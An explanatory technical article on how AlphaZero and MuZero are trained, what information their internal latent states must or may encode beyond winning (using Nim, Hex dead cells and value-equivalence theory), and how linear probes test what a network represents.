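# What AlphaZero and MuZero internal states encode beyond what winning requires

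## How AlphaZero and MuZero learn, and what each is given

AlphaZero and MuZero are game-playing computer programs that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, presented in 2017 and 2019. Both play chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go at a superhuman level, and MuZero also plays Atari video games. Neither learned from records of human games. Each began with a neural network set to random values, which at first played random moves, and improved through self-play, which means training on games the program plays against itself.

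In *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report that after about nine hours of training, their program won 155 and lost six of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. "AlphaZero" is the name of a method, and DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

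### AlphaZero's network

AlphaZero combines a neural network that evaluates a single position with a search that looks ahead. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists the network's input for chess, which is a stack of 119 planes, each an 8 by 8 grid. Twelve planes mark where the pieces stand, one for each type of piece on each side, and two more record whether the position has occurred before. These 14 planes are repeated for each of the last eight positions, which makes 112. The remaining seven hold the colour of the player to move, the move count, the four castling rights and the number of moves without progress, which can lead to a draw. The network therefore receives the location of every piece and does not have to infer it.

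What happens next matters for every experiment on AlphaZero's internal states. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, describe a body of 20 layers, each of which produces 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 numbers, or 256 for each square. From the second layer on, the numbers $z^l$ at layer $l$ follow from those of the layer before:

$$z^l = \text{ReLU}\left(z^{l-1} + g^l(z^{l-1})\right)$$

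Each layer, called a residual block, copies the previous layer's numbers, adds a correction $g^l$ that it computes from each square and its neighbours, and sets any negative results to zero (the ReLU). The numbers at any one layer are a latent state, a vector inside the network that represents the position. Because each block starts from a copy, a fact in the input can survive into late layers even if training never rewarded the network for keeping it.

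Two small output networks, or heads, take the last layer's output. One produces the value, an estimate of the expected result from −1 (loss) to +1 (win), and the other produces the policy, a probability for each possible next move. In chess the policy has 8 × 8 × 73 = 4,672 entries. The 73 entries for each starting square cover 56 queen-like moves (eight directions, up to seven squares), eight knight moves and nine ways to promote a pawn to something other than a queen. Most of these moves are illegal in any given position, and the program sets their probabilities to zero.

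### Search and self-play

Before each move AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position. A single pass, or simulation, goes like this:

1. Starting at the current position, the program follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a position that is new.
2. The network evaluates the new position and returns a value and a policy. If the game is over there, the program uses the true result instead.
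3. The program adds the position to the tree and averages its value into the record of every move on the path that led there.

At each step down the tree the program has to choose a branch. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the rule in the form that KataGo, a later Go program built on AlphaZero's method, uses. The program picks the move with the highest

$$V + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum N}}{1 + N}$$

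where $V$ is the average value found so far beyond that move, $P$ is the policy's probability for it, $N$ is the number of earlier visits to it, $\sum N$ is the number of visits to all the moves at that point, and $c$ is a constant (1.1 in KataGo). The second term is a bonus for neglected moves. After 100 visits in all, a move with probability 0.5 and 99 visits has a bonus of about 0.055, while an untried move with probability 0.05 has 0.55. So a move that the network rates poorly still gets a look, and a favourite loses its lead if the positions beyond it turn out badly. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes the benefit as search challenging the network's first impression.

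In training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations per move and turns the visit counts at the root (the current position) into a probability distribution, $\pi$. If 480 of the 800 simulations began with a certain knight move, that move gets a probability of 0.6. The program draws each move from $\pi$, playing both sides until the game ends. A little random noise added to the policy at the root keeps the games varied.

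Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce a loss, a measure of error that Silver and colleagues write as

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^\top \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the result of the game (−1, 0 or +1) and $v$ is the network's value, so the first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result. The second penalises a policy $p$ that differs from the search's distribution $\pi$. The third discourages large parameters, and its $c$ is a different constant from the one in the search rule. The updated network then guides the next games. As its predictions improve, so does the search, which gives the network better targets to train on. The chess run used 44 million games.

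### MuZero's learned model

AlphaZero's search depends on a perfect simulator. When it considers a knight move, the rules of chess produce the exact position that follows, and the network receives that position as a fresh input. MuZero has no such simulator inside its search. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced it with three connected networks:

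- The representation network $h$ turns the observed boards or screens into an initial latent state: $s^0 = h(o_1, \ldots, o_t)$.
- The dynamics network $g$ takes a latent state and a candidate move, and produces a predicted reward and the next latent state: $r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$.
- The prediction network $f$ reads a policy and a value off any latent state: $p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$.

Applying $g$ again and again, one chosen move at a time and without another look at the real board, is called unrolling. The search runs entirely on unrolled states. In training, the program takes a position from a stored game, unrolls the model along the next five moves that it actually played, and compares the predictions at every step with what happened. The supplement to the version in *Nature*, *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model*, gives the joint loss as

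$$l_t(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} l^p(\pi_{t+k}, p_t^k) + \sum_{k=0}^{K} l^v(z_{t+k}, v_t^k) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} l^r(u_{t+k}, r_t^k) + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

with $K = 5$. The first sum compares the policy at each unrolled step with the distribution that the search found at that point of the real game. The second compares value with outcome and the third compares predicted with observed reward, $u$. In board games the reward term is zero and $z$ is simply the final result, so what remains is AlphaZero's loss, applied to the present position and to five imagined successors.

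No term measures whether anyone could reconstruct the board or the screen from the latent state. Schrittwieser and colleagues are explicit that this was deliberate: they wanted to spare the model from storing detail that planning does not need. Nor does any term require the state that $g$ predicts for the position after a move to match the state that $h$ computes once the move is on the board, as de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) note in *Visualizing MuZero Models*. (EfficientZero, a successor, added an objective of that kind, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).)

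*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) cites MuZero as a demonstration that a model can control its environment well while discarding detail from its observations. MuZero's loss has no term for reconstructing observations, so the latent state can discard detail, but it doesn't have to, because the loss doesn't penalise extra information. The state also has enough room to encode the board, since a chess square is either empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, and MuZero's latent state has 256 numbers for every square. Whether it does encode the board has to be tested by experiment.

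MuZero's model is good enough to plan with. In Go, MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength. With ten seconds of search per move, it also played about as well as a search using a perfect simulator, even though its searches during training took only about a tenth of a second. This is evidence about how accurate its values and policies are deep in the search tree, but it doesn't show what else its states contain.

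The table sets out what each program receives in board games and what it has to learn.

| | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Current position | Full board, with the last eight positions | Full board, with the last eight positions (100 in chess, so that it can predict draws) |
| Position after a candidate move | The rules supply it exactly | The dynamics network must learn to predict a latent state |
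| Legal moves | The rules supply them throughout the search | The game supplies them at the root only; the policy must learn them elsewhere |
| End of the game | The rules stop the search and score the position | The search can run past the end; the value must learn to stay constant there |
| Result of each finished game | The game supplies it | The game supplies it |
| Value and policy | Learned | Learned |

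AlphaZero's latent state only has to support predictions about the current position, because the simulator supplies the next position in full. MuZero's latent state must also carry forward whatever later predictions will need. DeepMind's claim that MuZero masters games without knowing the rules needs a small qualification, since the real game environment still blocks illegal moves and provides the final result.

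### "Trained only on winning"

People often say that programs like AlphaZero and MuZero are trained only on winning, which is nearly right as a description of the outside information they receive. No human labels positions or recommends moves, and the margin of victory doesn't count. De Vries and colleagues make the same point about MuZero, whose policy and value targets both ultimately derive from reward.

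The phrase is wrong as a description of what the network learns to output. The network also learns to match the search's distribution over moves, which has 4,672 entries in chess, and these distributions are far more plentiful than game results. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) explains that the program records a search distribution at every position it visits, but has a value target only once the game ends, when it assigns the same final outcome to every position in the game. Wu therefore counts one independent, noisy sample of the result per game, against many samples for the policy. AlphaZero's 44 million chess games yielded 44 million results. Its 700,000 training steps, each on a batch of 4,096 positions, compared the policy with a search distribution about 2.9 billion times.

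Suppose three moves all win. The result is the same for each, but the search may have visited one 500 times and another 20 times, and the loss trains the network to reproduce that split. The network therefore learns something about how the search behaves as well as who wins, and we should expect its internal states to reflect both.

Even the game result can depend on the network's own evaluations. In the training run that McGrath and colleagues studied, 80% of the self-play games could end by resignation before checkmate, when the network estimated a player's expected score at 5% or less.

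Wu trained KataGo to predict the final score and which player would own each point of the Go board, in addition to the winner and the moves. Wu reasoned that the result of a lost game doesn't show which region of the board was responsible, whereas an ownership target locates the mistake. The added targets made learning noticeably more efficient. A map of territory inside KataGo is therefore unsurprising, because the training loss rewards it directly. A similar map inside AlphaZero would have to be a by-product of predicting results and moves.

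### The question

Do the internal states of AlphaZero and MuZero encode only information relevant to the result and the choice of move, or do they also encode the structure of the board, concepts human players would recognise, and facts that make no difference to the game?

What AlphaZero and MuZero encode in their internal states bears on goal–knowledge separability, the degree to which an agent's knowledge can be kept and used when its goal is replaced. In board games, neither program takes a goal as input. The aim of winning enters through the training targets, and the same latent state feeds both the value and the policy. If that state encodes little more than who is winning and which moves are good, little of it could be reused for another goal on the same board, such as losing as quickly as possible. If it also encodes where the pieces stand, what they attack and how a move will change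 the position, much of that knowledge could in principle serve the new goal, and only the parts that turn it into values and moves would need retraining.

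## What winning requires a state to contain

A network can hold more information than winning requires only if winning requires a definite amount. "Requires" can mean at least three things here, and the amount differs greatly between them.

- Information may be needed for present predictions, meaning the value and policy of the current position. Two positions can then share one latent state whenever their values and policies agree.
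- Information may be needed for future predictions. Two positions can then share a latent state only if every sequence of moves takes them to positions whose values and policies still agree.
- Information may be useful for computation. A network with a fixed number of layers can't always get from the board to the answer in one step, so it may work out intermediate quantities that appear in neither output.

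AlphaZero's latent state has to support only present predictions, and MuZero's has to support future ones as well.

### An example in Nim

Nim is small enough to show the difference exactly. Players take turns removing one or more counters from any one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The player to move loses against perfect play exactly when the XOR of the heap sizes is 0. XOR combines the sizes in binary, giving 1 in each column with an odd number of ones and 0 in every other column. This rule works because every move from a position with XOR 0 makes the XOR nonzero, some move from any other position makes it 0, and the empty board has XOR 0.

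The positions (1,2,3) and (2,2,0) both have XOR 0, so both are losing for the player to move. The table shows the same two moves played from each.

| | From (1,2,3) | From (2,2,0) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | XOR 0, losing | XOR 0, losing |
| Take 1 from heap 1 | (0,2,3), XOR 1, winning | (1,2,0), XOR 3, winning |
| Take 1 from heap 2 | (0,1,3), XOR 2, winning | (1,1,0), XOR 0, losing |

A code for the current value can represent the starting positions (0,2,3) and (1,2,0) identically. A model that has to predict values two moves ahead cannot merge them, because the same two moves lead to different results. If the model must also predict the best move, one step is enough to separate them, because the only winning move is to take 1 from heap 3 in (0,2,3) and 1 from heap 2 in (1,2,0).

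Storing the XOR itself doesn't help, even though it completely decides the game. The XOR is 0 in both starting positions, but the same move changes it to 1 in one and 3 in the other. To update the XOR, a model needs the size of the heap that changed.

Three heaps of up to three counters can form 64 positions, 16 of them losing. Storing a position's value takes one bit, and storing the full position takes six. A model needs all six to determine which moves are legal, because if a heap is larger in one position than in another, removing as many counters as the larger heap holds is legal only in the first position. This requirement applies to MuZero's search but not to AlphaZero's.

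Winning a game can require less than knowing the value of every position. In Nim, a player who moves first from (3,3,3) can remove one whole heap and then copy each of the opponent's moves in the other heap. This wins without computing the XOR of the heap sizes. What a network needs therefore depends on which positions and continuations it has to handle, and in self-play those depend on how the program plays.

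### Quantities that help with the computation

The XOR also gives an example of information that is useful for computation. A network could count the ones in each binary column, check whether each count is odd or even, and classify the position as losing if all are even. For (1,2,3), which is 01, 10 and 11 in binary, both columns contain two ones, so the position is losing. Such a network would have the column parities somewhere in its middle layers, although the value needs only the final yes or no.

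Nim doesn't require a network to compute parities. A lookup table with 64 entries would give the same values without them. With ten heaps of up to three counters, however, the table would need about a million entries, and computing parities would take far less memory. The intermediate quantities a network uses depend on its size, architecture and training, so nobody can derive them from the rules of the game.

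Even if a quantity is useful, training may not find it. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim and found that they coped only with fewer than ten heaps, when they would have expected the programs to handle more than 50. On larger boards the value network did no better than random guessing, and the policy network gave the search no useful guidance. Zhou and Riis attribute this to neural networks' difficulty in learning parity, and point out that hiding a small part of a Nim position removes all correlation between the visible part and the result. On the 64-position board, for example, exactly one of the four possible sizes of a hidden heap makes the position losing, whatever the other two heaps contain. A partial view of a chess board is usually still informative, since an extra queen suggests an advantage even if half the board is covered. A chess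 network can therefore improve gradually by learning rough features, whereas a Nim network improves little until it has learned nearly the whole rule.

Experiments on latent states can show that a trained network lacks something perfect prediction requires, or that it contains a quantity perfect prediction doesn't require because that quantity was a convenient intermediate step in computing its predictions.

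### Dead cells in Hex

Every counter in Nim can matter to who wins, but some facts about a Hex position never do. In Hex, two players take turns colouring the cells of a hexagonal grid, each trying to connect their own pair of opposite sides with a chain of their colour. One player always succeeds, so there are no draws.

In Hex, an empty cell is dead if its colour cannot affect the winner, however the rest of the board is filled. *A handicap strategy for Hex* (Henderson and Hayward, 2015) gives this definition and the equivalent one that a dead cell lies on no minimal winning path. *New Hex Patterns for Fill and Prune* (Fabiano and Hayward, 2020) extends the term to stones, calling a stone dead if removing it would leave a dead cell. It also restates an earlier theorem that filling a dead cell with either colour preserves the winner under best play, whoever moves next.

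Take two boards that differ only in the colour of one dead stone. They have the same winner now. They also have the same legal moves, because the cell is occupied on both. And the cell stays dead, since every way of completing a later position is also a way of completing the present one. No continuation can ever separate the two boards, so a model may always merge them, however far ahead it has to predict. (Normal alternating play can't produce both boards with the same player to move, because the stone counts would differ. Exchanging the colours of one dead black stone and one dead white stone avoids the problem.)

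The colour of a dead stone is outcome-irrelevant information, meaning facts about a position that change neither the result nor the best moves under any continuation. Two other kinds of Hex cell show what each part of that definition excludes.

A player captures a set of empty cells if they can make every cell in it either dead or their own colour, even when the opponent moves first there. Henderson and Hayward explain that colouring the whole set for that player leaves the result unchanged under perfect play. But the player must still answer if the opponent moves in the set, because playing elsewhere may change the result. A code for the current value can therefore treat an empty captured set as already filled, but predicting what happens after a mistake requires telling the two apart.

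Fabiano and Hayward's "mutual fill" patterns show why the definition includes the best moves. In these patterns, one can colour some cells black and others white without changing who wins. On the empty 2×2 board, however, doing so turns a losing corner move into a winning one, which changes the correct policy but not the value.

### Value equivalence

Value equivalence is a general way to say which differences between a model and its environment matter. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it for any environment with states, actions and rewards. A model here is a pair $m = (r, p)$, where $r$ gives the expected reward for an action in a state and $p$ gives the probabilities of the next state. Planning uses the model through an update called the Bellman operator. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that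 assigns a number to each state, the updated function is

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}_{A \sim \pi,\; S' \sim p}\left[r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\right]$$

The new number for state $s$ is the expected immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. Repeating the update from any starting function converges to $v_\pi$, the true value of following $\pi$.

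Let $\tilde m$ be a learned model and $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$ the update that it produces. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if

$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and all } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

Suppose a move always leads to a draw. One model predicts the draw, and another predicts a win or a loss with equal probability. Under a value function that assigns 1 to a win, 0 to a draw and −1 to a loss, both models give the correct expected value of 0, so both are value equivalent for that function. Under a second function that assigns 1 to a draw and 0 to any other result, the first model gives the correct value of 1 and the second gives 0, so only the first is value equivalent for both functions. Adding policies can also rule out incorrect models, because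 a mistake about where a move leads affects the expected value only under a policy that sometimes plays the move.

Each added policy or function can therefore only shrink the set of permitted models or leave it alone. If $\Pi$ contains all policies and $\mathcal{V}$ all functions, nothing remains but the true environment. Grimm and colleagues also bound the rate. For an environment with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, where the agent already knows the rewards, $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions leave a set of transition models $\mathbb{P}(\Pi,\mathcal{V})$ with

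$$\dim \mathbb{P}(\Pi,\mathcal{V}) \le |S|\left(|S||A| - mk\right)$$

The dimension is how many numbers in the model can still vary. With ten states and two actions, it starts at 180. Two policies and five functions lower the bound on it to 100, and two policies and ten functions lower the bound to zero. With one policy, ten functions lower the bound only to 100, and more functions can't lower it further because at most ten can be independent over ten states.

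MuZero is demanding on this scale. Grimm and colleagues interpret its training as a form of value equivalence in which the policies are sequences of moves drawn from MuZero's own policy, and the functions include the components of the policy output as well as the value. In chess that would add 4,672 functions, one per policy entry. They suggest that this breadth may explain why MuZero outperformed earlier programs with similar models. The number of functions is still tiny compared with the number of chess positions, so the bound leaves the model a great deal of freedom.

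Grimm and colleagues assume that the agent already has a well-defined state and ask only how the model may treat it. They leave open whether value equivalence also determines what a learned state representation must contain. They show that a model may get many things wrong without harming planning. A natural extension is that a latent state may omit the same things. The Nim and Hex examples support this extension, but the theorems don't cover it.

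### Proper value equivalence and MuZero's loss

Value equivalence has an awkward feature, which is that with enough functions it demands a perfect model, including a perfect model of things that don't matter. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, removed it by comparing the model and the environment after many updates rather than one. For $k$ updates, the permitted models are

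$$\mathcal{M}^k(\Pi,\mathcal{V}) = \{\tilde m : \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^k v = \mathcal{T}_\pi^k v \text{ for all } \pi \in \Pi,\ v \in \mathcal{V}\}$$

As $k$ grows without limit, the starting function ceases to matter and each side converges to a value function. What is left is proper value equivalence:

$$\mathcal{M}^\infty(\Pi) = \{\tilde m : \tilde v_\pi = v_\pi \text{ for all } \pi \in \Pi\}$$

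The model only has to give the correct value for each policy in $\Pi$. Adding policies still shrinks the set of models that meet this condition, but the set can contain many models even when $\Pi$ includes every policy. Grimm and colleagues prove that any of those models is sufficient for perfect planning, because a policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. The guarantee holds as long as $\Pi$ includes every deterministic policy, meaning every policy that always picks the same action in a given state.

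A model can give every policy the right value while predicting impossible moves. In a grid world called Four Rooms, Grimm and colleagues sampled a model that was properly value equivalent for all policies and traced the paths it predicted. Many of the steps were diagonal, which the real environment doesn't allow, but the errors cancelled out when the values were computed.

They also discuss superfluous features. Suppose a state has two parts, $x$ and $y$, and the value of every policy in $\Pi$ depends only on $x$. Proper value equivalence then permits models that assign any behaviour at all to $y$, while one-step equivalence over all functions doesn't. Their example of $y$ is the background of an image. The colour of a dead stone is another, provided that no policy in $\Pi$ reacts to it, for instance by resigning whenever a dead stone is white.

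The connection to MuZero runs through a simplified version of its loss:

$$\ell(s_t) = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\left(V_{t+k} - v(z_t^k)\right)^2 + \left(r_{t+k} - \tilde r(z_t^k)\right)^2$$

Here $z_t^k$ is the latent state after $k$ unrolled steps, and $v$ and $\tilde r$ are the value and reward that the network predicts from it. The target $V_{t+k}$ adds up the next $n$ real rewards and then the network's own value estimate for the state that follows. Grimm and colleagues prove that for some constant $C$,

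$$\lVert v_\pi - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^K v_\pi \rVert_{d_\pi}^2 \le C\, \mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[\ell(S_t)]$$

The left side measures how far the model is from proper value equivalence for the policy $\pi$ that generated the training games, averaged over the states $d_\pi$ that this policy visits. Reducing the loss lowers an upper bound on that error.

The proof covers one fixed behaviour policy, whereas MuZero's policy changes throughout training. It replaces the search's value estimate with the network's, uses squared errors where MuZero uses a categorical loss, and omits the policy term from the loss. It also assumes that the largest error in the value estimate at any state is at most a fixed multiple of the average error. The constant contains $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, which grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1. Board-game training uses the undiscounted final result, so the theorem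 describes MuZero on Atari games better than MuZero on chess.

Even if all this is granted, the conclusion covers only one policy, while the guarantee of perfect planning requires it to hold for every deterministic policy. Grimm and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by storing MuZero's past policies and adding loss terms for them, which slightly improved the median score over 57 Atari games. The accuracy of MuZero's model for policies unlike its own has to be measured.

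Training requires less of latent states when the program follows a single policy. The Nim positions (1,2,3) and (2,2,0) lead to different values only along certain lines of play, such as taking 1 from heap 1 and then 1 from heap 2. MuZero's loss covers predictions along moves that it actually played, up to five at a time. If self-play never included a line that separates the two positions, MuZero could predict the same values for both without increasing its loss. In practice, the random choice of moves and the noise at the root make the program try many lines, so training requires it to predict more than its most likely continuations but not all possible ones.

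### When predicting costs recovers the whole state

Researchers have proved that predicting future rewards alone recovers everything about the state in linear quadratic Gaussian control, a standard class of problems in engineering. In these problems, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the control input, plus random noise. The controller gets noisy, partial observations and tries to minimize a cost that is quadratic in the state and the input.

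Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, learned a latent state by predicting costs, without predicting observations. They found that the cost at a single moment may reveal too little, while the total over several steps can be enough. For example, suppose a state consists of a distance $p$ from a target and a drift $q$. At each step $p$ becomes $0.5p + q$ and $q$ becomes $0.5q$, and the cost is $p^2$. The states $(0,0)$ and $(0,2)$ both cost 0 now, but one step later they cost 0 and 4, so, as in Nim, the difference shows only when one looks ahead.

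The condition that makes this work is cost observability. With no noise and no control input, the total cost over enough steps must be positive for every nonzero state. For a system with transition matrix $A$, cost matrix $Q$ and $d$ state variables, this amounts to

$$\bar Q = \sum_{t=0}^{d-1} (A^t)^\top Q A^t \succeq \mu^2 I \quad \text{for some } \mu > 0$$

so that every direction in the state space eventually has an effect on cost. Now add a third variable to the example, which decays on its own and never influences $p$. It plays the part of the dead stone. No total of future costs depends on it, the condition fails, and the theorem no longer applies. In other words, the theorem shows that cost prediction recovers the full state in systems where the full state matters to cost.

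Part II of *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a method modelled on MuZero that learns the latent dynamics by predicting later costs. It assumes cost observability, a stable system, control inputs that can move the state in every direction, and observations that eventually reveal every direction. Under these assumptions, the method recovers the best available estimate of the state up to a rescaling and a rotation or reflection. It can also determine the number of state variables. The resulting controller's excess cost shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, where $T$ is the length of the training run.

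The leftover rotation also causes a problem when predicting the next state. Costs depend on squared lengths, which rotation doesn't change, so fitting the present cost determines the latent state only up to one rotation, and fitting the next cost determines the predicted next state only up to another. The two states can therefore end up in different coordinates. Tian and colleagues solve this by fitting a matrix that aligns each predicted state with the state computed from the next observations. They say that MuZero avoids the problem by predicting several steps ahead. This matters for reading information out of MuZero's states, because an unrolled state might contain the full board but encode it differently from a freshly computed state.

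Two features of the setting limit what the result implies for games. First, the code is linear by design. Without control inputs, the states $(0,2)$ and $(0,-2)$ always have identical costs, so a flexible neural network could merge them when predicting those costs, but a linear code can't. Second, the training data come from random control inputs that push the system in every direction, whereas self-play concentrates on moves the program rates highly. The result does refute the general claim that training on a single number per step must produce an impoverished state. If everything in the state eventually affects that number, predicting it far enough ahead can require the whole state.

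### From "may be discarded" to "is discarded"

MuZero's loss allows the latent state to omit information irrelevant to the outcome but doesn't directly penalise keeping it. The penalty on large parameters is the only term that might favour discarding this information, and in a residual network it can instead favour keeping it. Each residual block adds a learned correction to its input, so a block whose correction is zero passes its input on unchanged. To erase a number, the block has to add a negative correction of at least the same size, which takes nonzero parameters and so increases the penalty.

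The first layer is an exception, because it has no earlier layer to copy. If an input were useless in every position, its first-layer weights could fall to zero, and it would never reach the rest of the network. But the colour of a stone on a given cell matters in most Hex positions, so the network needs a way to carry it forward and could drop it only where it recognised that the stone was dead.

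Recognising dead cells can be hard. Some match simple patterns of neighbouring stones, but Henderson and Hayward cite a proof in *Dead Cell Analysis in Hex and the Shannon Game* (Björnsson, Hayward and colleagues, 2007) that identifying dead cells is co-NP-complete when the game is generalised from the Hex board to planar graphs. A fast method that handled every case of the generalised game would prove P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. A network that removed all outcome-irrelevant information would have to identify dead cells, even though doing so would not directly reduce its loss where its value and policy were already right.

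The search distributions that train the policy can also depend on facts that don't affect the game. If an early network happens to rate a move higher when some dead stone is black, the search may visit that move more often, and the next network trains on a target that depends on the stone's colour. The game results should weaken this dependence if it leads to bad moves, but they don't correct it when it only affects the choice between two winning moves.

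Other factors favour discarding facts that winning does not require. Space in the latent state is limited, and a network may overwrite an unused fact with something more useful. When Grimm and colleagues restricted the capacity of their models in small test environments in 2020, models trained for value equivalence led to better play than models trained to predict every transition, and the advantage was largest under the tightest restrictions. It is less clear that space is short in AlphaZero or MuZero, which have 256 numbers per square. Treating equivalent positions alike should also help a network generalise from fewer games, although the output heads can do this by ignoring a fact that is still present in the state.

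MuZero computes its initial state from the real board, but it computes each later state from the one before it and a move. Training corrects the dynamics network's errors about stones that matter, because those errors make the value and policy predictions worse. Errors about a dead stone don't affect these predictions, so they can build up with each step. The stone's colour could therefore be easy to recover from the initial state but hard to recover from the state five moves later.

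## What a probe can and cannot show

Researchers test whether a latent state contains a fact about a position, such as the colour of a stone, by training a probe. A probe is a second, much simpler model that predicts the fact from the state's numbers, called activations. The fact is expressed as a concept, which is a function that assigns each position a number, such as the difference in pawns, or a yes/no label, such as "has a bishop pair" (one bishop on light squares and one on dark). The network doesn't change while the probe trains.

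A statement like "AlphaZero knows about bishop pairs" could mean four different things, and each demands its own evidence.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | The activations allow someone to predict the concept | A probe beats guessing on positions outside its training set |
| Computed | The network has worked the concept out, so it is easier to read from the activations than from the input | The same kind of probe does worse on the raw input and on an untrained network |
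| Used | The concept's representation affects the value or policy | Altering that part of the activations changes the outputs more than an equally large random alteration |
| Unneeded | The network holds the concept although winning doesn't require it | A probe succeeds, and the rules of the game show that the concept is outcome-irrelevant |

A probe can decode information that the network has not computed. For example, it can decode the number of white pawns at the first layer, because the input planes show every pawn. A network might also use a fact that winning doesn't require, such as the colour of a dead stone.

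### The sparse linear probe

McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero's chess network one layer at a time. Let $z_n$ be the layer's 16,384 activations for training position $n$, and $c_n$ the value of the concept there. The probe predicts $w^\top z_n + b$, with the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ chosen to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(w^\top z_n + b - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert_1 + \lambda|b|$$

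The first term is the average squared error. The second penalises $\lVert w\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This drives most of the weights to exactly zero, which is why the probe is called sparse. Without the penalty, a probe with 16,384 weights and at most 100,000 training positions could fit chance patterns in its training set. For yes/no concepts, the probe applies $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ to $w^\top z_n + b$ to get a probability.

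The score for a numerical concept, measured on new positions, is

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - \hat c_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar c)^2}$$

where $\hat c_m$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar c$ the concept's average. Perfect predictions give 1, and predicting the average every time gives 0. For yes/no concepts, McGrath and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative positions, so guessing is right half the time, and they rescaled the result to 2 × accuracy − 1. An accuracy of 0.90 becomes a score of 0.80.

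Selectivity is the probe's accuracy minus its accuracy on a control, a similar task with the meaningful structure removed. If the two accuracies are 0.90 and 0.65, selectivity is 0.25. On the rescaled score, they become 0.80 and 0.30, and selectivity becomes 0.50, so scores and selectivities from different studies aren't directly comparable.

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that no $r^2$ threshold determines whether a concept is present. They trust comparisons more, such as a sharp rise in $r^2$ from one layer or stage of training to the next.

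### What a network can add to its input

A network's activations are a function of its input, so they can't distinguish two positions that have identical inputs. Information theory states this as the data processing inequality. For a concept $C$, an input $X$ and activations $Z$,

$$I(C;Z) \le I(C;X)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. AlphaZero's input already determines every concept that is a function of the position, and a powerful enough probe could compute any of them from the raw board.

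In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues proved the corresponding result for Google's language model BERT, whose activations contain no more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. They concluded that researchers should always use the most accurate probe available, because it gives the tightest estimate of the information present. In their view, there is no difference between a representation encoding a concept and a probe learning to compute it.

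That seems right about total information, but it leaves out how hard the information is to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message, which contains everything the original does but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. They define usable information relative to a limited family of predictors $\mathcal{V}$:

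$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to C) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(C) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid Z)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(C)$ is the lowest average prediction loss the family can achieve without using $Z$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid Z)$ is the lowest it can achieve using $Z$. Computation can increase usable information. If the family contains only linear predictors with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, usable information equals $r^2$ times the variance of the concept, so a higher $r^2$ in a later layer means the network has made the concept easier to read.

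A network can make a concept readable by a linear probe without adding information, as the parities that decide Nim show. Take two binary digits, $a$ and $b$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let the concept be their XOR, which is 1 when they differ. No linear probe on $a$ and $b$ does better than always predicting 0.5, so $r^2 = 0$. Now suppose one unit in the network does the step that a linear probe can't, computing $h = \text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, which is 1 only when both digits are 1. The XOR is then exactly $a + b - 2h$, so a linear probe that can also read $h$ reaches $r^2 = 1$.

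The right probe therefore depends on the claim. The strongest available probe is best for testing whether the internal state still contains a fact in any form, such as the colour of a dead stone after several unrolled moves. Testing whether the network has computed a concept requires a probe too weak to compute that concept on its own.

### Controls

Probing the raw input shows how well a linear model can predict the concept before the network processes it. If the score is as high on the raw input as in the tenth layer, the probe gives no evidence that the network computes the concept.

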